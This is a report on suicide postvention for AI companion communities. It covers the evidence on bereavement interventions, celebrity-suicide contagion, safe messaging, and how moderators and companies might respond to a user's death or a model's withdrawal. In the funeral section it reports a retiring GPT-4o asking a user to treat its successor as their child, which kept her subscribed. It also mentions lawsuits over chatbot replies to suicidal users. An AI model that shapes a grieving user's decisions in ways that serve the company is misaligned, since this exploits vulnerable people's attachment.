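Schools usually also have rules about memorials. The common advice is to memorialize a student who died by suicide in the same way as any other student, because a grander tribute could make suicide look like a way to win admiration. Staff may leave flowers and notes in place for a few days and then offer them to the family. For months afterward, they keep checking on the students they were worried about, particularly around birthdays and graduation.

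### What controlled studies found

*Effectiveness of interventions for people bereaved through suicide* (Andriessen, Krysinska and colleagues, 2019) found only 11 controlled studies published between 1984 and 2018, and rated nine as weak and two as moderate. In one of the better studies, ten weekly group sessions reduced anxiety and depression among children who had lost a parent or sibling, though many families in the comparison group dropped out.

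Another pair of studies shows why a comparison group matters. A small trial with widowed people found that several aspects of grief eased after group therapy. When the researchers repeated it with 47 people, both groups improved, and therapy did no better than social and recreational meetings. Company may have helped people as much as therapy did, or they may have improved with time.

A Dutch trial offered families bereaved by suicide four counselling sessions at home, three to six months after the death. Thirteen months after the death, the 68 people who had received counselling fared no better than the other 54 on complicated grief (grief that stays severe and disabling), depression or suicidal thoughts. A second analysis suggested that counselling did help participants who had suicidal thoughts at the start. If that is right, it would be better to find the people at risk than to counsel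 everyone. But the trial was small, and results for part of a sample are often not replicated.

Earlier reviews were somewhat more favourable about grief. *Grief interventions for people bereaved by suicide*, a 2017 review by Linde, Treml and colleagues, covered seven studies. SBU, a Swedish government agency, reports in *Interventions for people bereaved through suicide* that five of the interventions reduced grief on at least one measure. That is an easy standard to meet, since a study with several measures has several chances of a positive result. *Post-suicide Intervention Programs*, a 2011 review by Szumilas and Kutcher, found that counselling generally reduced relatives' distress in the short term. Andriessen and colleagues report that this review found no evidence that any of its 16 programmes reduced suicide or suicide attempts.

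Andriessen and colleagues write that none of the 11 studies they reviewed measured suicidal behaviour, but their summary of an Australian school study lists it as an outcome. In that study, a psychiatrist held one 90-minute session for 63 close friends of students who had died. Eight months later, the friends did not differ detectably from 63 other students in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but a study of that size could miss even a large effect.

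In the Danish study described earlier, 0.80% of people whose partner had died by suicide later died by suicide themselves. A trial that counted deaths would need almost 6,000 such people in each group, followed for years, to have a good chance of detecting the effect of a programme that halved that figure.

Recent research has not filled the gap. *Suicide Postvention Service Models and Guidelines 2014–2019* found eight newer studies, most of them without a control group. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an SMS‐Based Brief Contact Intervention* (McGill, Bhullar and colleagues, 2025) tested an intervention that a company could afford: seven automated text messages over six weeks about grief, relationships and finding help. The comparison group received a link to the same material. The researchers wanted 532 participants but recruited 99, of whom 31 completed the final survey. They detected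 no benefit, but with so few participants they were unlikely to detect one.

McGill and colleagues screened out anyone who was currently suicidal, yet half the participants reported having had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers recommend that services already in contact with bereaved people send such messages soon after the death. A companion company that waited until after a crisis to recruit participants would probably have the same trouble finding them.

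### How large the contagion effect is

The best estimates of contagion come from studies of news about celebrity suicides. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 14 studies and found that suicides rose by 13% (confidence interval 8% to 18%) after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, typically over a follow-up of four weeks. When reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. In the United States, a 13% rise would mean nearly 500 extra deaths in four weeks.

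The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers saw signs that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. The studies also compared periods before and after the news, so another event at the same time could explain part of any rise.

Each additional article of general reporting on suicide was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, but the confidence interval included no effect. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% because it is the change per article, usually measured over a single day. It also averages articles that might do harm with others that might help.

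A user who dies is rarely a celebrity, so the 13% probably doesn't apply to the general public after such a death. But the person may have been well known within a forum and much like its other members. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and found that people seem more likely to imitate someone of their own nationality, age and gender. Forum members might feel a similar bond because they all have an unusual kind of relationship that outsiders mock. Austin Gordon saw a resemblance between his own conversations and those of Adam Raine, a stranger he had read about.

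Counting deaths in one forum could not reveal a 13% rise in suicides. In a forum of 100,000 members with the usual American suicide rate, that rise would add only 0.14 deaths in four weeks, or one extra death for about every seven forums of that size. Two deaths close together would be alarming but could easily be a coincidence.

### Safe messaging

In their guidelines for reporting on suicide, the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention advise journalists to say where people can find help and to tell stories of people who coped with a crisis. They advise against describing the method or place, quoting a suicide note, or blaming a death on a single cause.

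*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of news coverage before and after countries introduced guidelines for reporting on suicide. Afterwards, reports were 56% more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, 33% more likely to leave out the method, and 16% more likely to avoid attributing suicide to a single cause. Most other practices, such as using photographs or sensational headlines, did not clearly change.

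The effect on deaths is much less certain. In the three studies that counted suicides, the rate was 3% lower after the guidelines, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest fall was in Austria, especially in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Following the guidelines takes little effort and probably does no harm, so the weak evidence on deaths isn't a good reason to ignore them.

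Coverage of AI companions often breaks the rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause. Futurism wrote in a headline that ChatGPT had killed Gordon, although he had also lost a relationship and was in treatment. The rule against publishing suicide notes is harder to apply, because a lawsuit may include someone's last conversation with a chatbot, which can resemble a note but is also the best public evidence of how the model behaved. Journalists can describe the model's failures and quote its replies sparingly without reprinting the user's last messages or anything about the method.

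Campaigners against a shutdown have good reason to tell a company that some users may be in danger. But telling thousands of distressed users that people will die if the model is withdrawn could make suicide seem a normal response to the loss, or even a way to prove a point. It would be safer to warn the company about the risk and to tell other users about people who lost a companion and got through it.

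### When a companion user dies

If a member of a companion forum died by suicide, moderators could follow much of the school plan, but the first steps would be harder. School staff know their students and can phone their families, whereas moderators may know only a username, and the family may never have heard of the forum or the companion. A report of a death could also be false. Until someone confirms it, moderators could say they have seen a worrying report, post sources of help and remove any details about method.

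Moderators would also have to find the people most affected without a class list. The obvious people to start with are the member's regular correspondents and anyone who has recently written about suicide. Moderators could message these people privately and ask whether someone nearby can be with them. But moderators can't assess suicide risk themselves, and they may be grieving too.

The community might also lose its companions because of the death. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after a teenager's suicide. Fortune (2026) reported that Yolanda Ma, an AI governance expert, connected China's new rules to a tradition of preventing problems in advance and mentioned the suicides of young Americans who had used AI companions. When a death leads to restrictions, users might mourn the person while resenting them or their family for the change. A company that has to act quickly could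 announce the safety reason without linking the change to a named person.

### The crisis posts on Replika's forum

The best-known attempt at crisis support after a withdrawal came in February 2023, as Replika's companions began refusing erotic roleplay. Moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted a list of resources that included suicide hotlines, though no human death had prompted the post. The blogger giovanh (2023) writes that the list stayed pinned at the top of the forum for weeks.

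The thread also gave users somewhere to grieve. In Know Your Meme's *Replika AI Shuts Down Erotic Role Play, Community Shares Suicide Prevention Resources* (2023), one user described feeling both grief and betrayal and worried about sounding overdramatic, and many others replied that it wasn't overdramatic. For people whose friends might laugh at them, that reassurance may have mattered as much as the hotline numbers. But nobody recorded how many users called a hotline, or whether anyone in danger read the post.

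The moderators provided information for everyone, but they are not known to have reached out to the people in most danger, as a school plan would require. Replika's owner, Luka, did less. Vice reported that users learned of the change from the administrator of a Facebook group, who attributed the news to Luka. An account that appeared to belong to the company's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had mentioned only new "safety measures and filters". One user complained in an open letter that "we are all speculating in the dark".

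Kuyda then wrote that the filters were "here to stay", but Luka restored the old version for earlier users the following month. It would have been better to say exactly what had changed, acknowledge that it hurt, and give a date for the next update. According to Futurism, one of the forum's most popular posts was a request for journalists to be sensitive, so members seem to have understood the importance of careful communication.

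### Funerals and the language of killing

Users have also created their own memorials. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, a user known as SkeweredKebab filmed a funeral for her digital husband, who had been "sentenced to death", Sixth Tone reported. Yang reports in *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media as users grieve ‘loss’* that other Chinese users wrote eulogies for partners lost to updates and server shutdowns.

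Schools limit memorials after a suicide because vulnerable students might identify with the person who died. This risk is much smaller with a funeral for a chatbot, which doesn't commemorate a suicide, and banning one would further dismiss users' grief. Writing about the loss might even help. In a study of 42 students bereaved by suicide, suicide-related grief fell more among those who wrote about the death in four 15-minute sessions than among those who wrote about trivial subjects. But the students wrote privately for researchers, whereas a public eulogy may attract ridicule or encourage users to outdo one another.

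Moderators should step in if someone memorializing a companion starts writing about their own death. A user who writes about joining a companion could mean moving to another app or dying, and the only way to find out is to ask. Moderators should reply privately to posts like this the same day, even if most prove harmless.

The funeral video also shows how a companion can influence its own farewell. SkeweredKebab had wanted to cancel her subscription, but she subscribed to GPT-5.2 after GPT-4o's request that she think of the new model as their child. The idea may have comforted her, but it also kept her paying and gave the new model a role in her grief that she might later regret.

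Many users describe a withdrawal as a killing. Giovanh wrote that people had their girlfriends "killed off by policy", and PC Gamer described users mourning "lobotomized" Replikas. Some of this is dark humour or protest. Someone who means it literally believes the company has murdered a loved one, and telling them to calm down will probably make things worse. But repeating the word "murder" on a forum every day may keep users angry and make acceptance harder. It can also hide a real emergency, because a post about an actual death looks much like the others.

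Moderators can let members call a model's retirement a death, while using "the model's retirement" or "the loss of your companion" in their own posts and asking members to clearly label any post about a human death. Companies should avoid sounding cheerful. The Daily Dot described an unverified screenshot, posted by a Reddit user, of instructions for GPT-4o to present its retirement as "positive, safe, and beneficial". A grieving user could reasonably find such a message insulting.

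### Which practices carry over, and who should be responsible

No trial has tested any of the practices below in an AI companion community. Experience in schools and families supports using them after a user's suicide, but their use after a companion is withdrawn is justified only by analogy.

| Practice | After a user's suicide | After a withdrawal with no human death |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the facts | Difficult, because members use pseudonyms | Easy, because the company knows what it changed |
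| Reaching the most affected | The person's online friends and members with suicidal thoughts | Members who say they can't cope, and heavy users who agree to contact |
| Safe messaging | Leave out the method and avoid a single-cause explanation | Avoid presenting suicide as an expected response |
| Limits on memorials | The same tribute as for any other member's death | Few limits, unless posts turn to the mourner's own death |
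| Longer follow-up | Months of contact with close friends | Contact for users who asked for it beforehand |

The company should carry most of the responsibility after a withdrawal because it chose the date, can contact every user and can pay for trained staff. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT encourages people at risk to contact a trusted person or a professional, and connects them with crisis services. That can help someone who is still talking to ChatGPT, but not a user who has left in anger and now posts only on a forum.

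Moderators can more easily reach those users, because they see the posts and members trust them. They are also volunteers, and many have probably lost a companion that day too. Before the announcement, a company could send them a draft statement and a list of local helplines, and pay an independent crisis organisation to take over when a member seems to be in danger. Moderators should be free to refuse the company's wording, since members might stop trusting them if they seemed to speak for the company.

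Health services should treat anyone who is suicidal, whatever the person has lost. They should also lead the response after a user's suicide, because neither a company that may be sued nor a volunteer should decide what bereaved people need. But a forum's members may live in dozens of countries, so no single service would be responsible for them all. Moderators could agree in advance on one organisation to advise them, and ask members to keep a local emergency number and the name of someone they trust.
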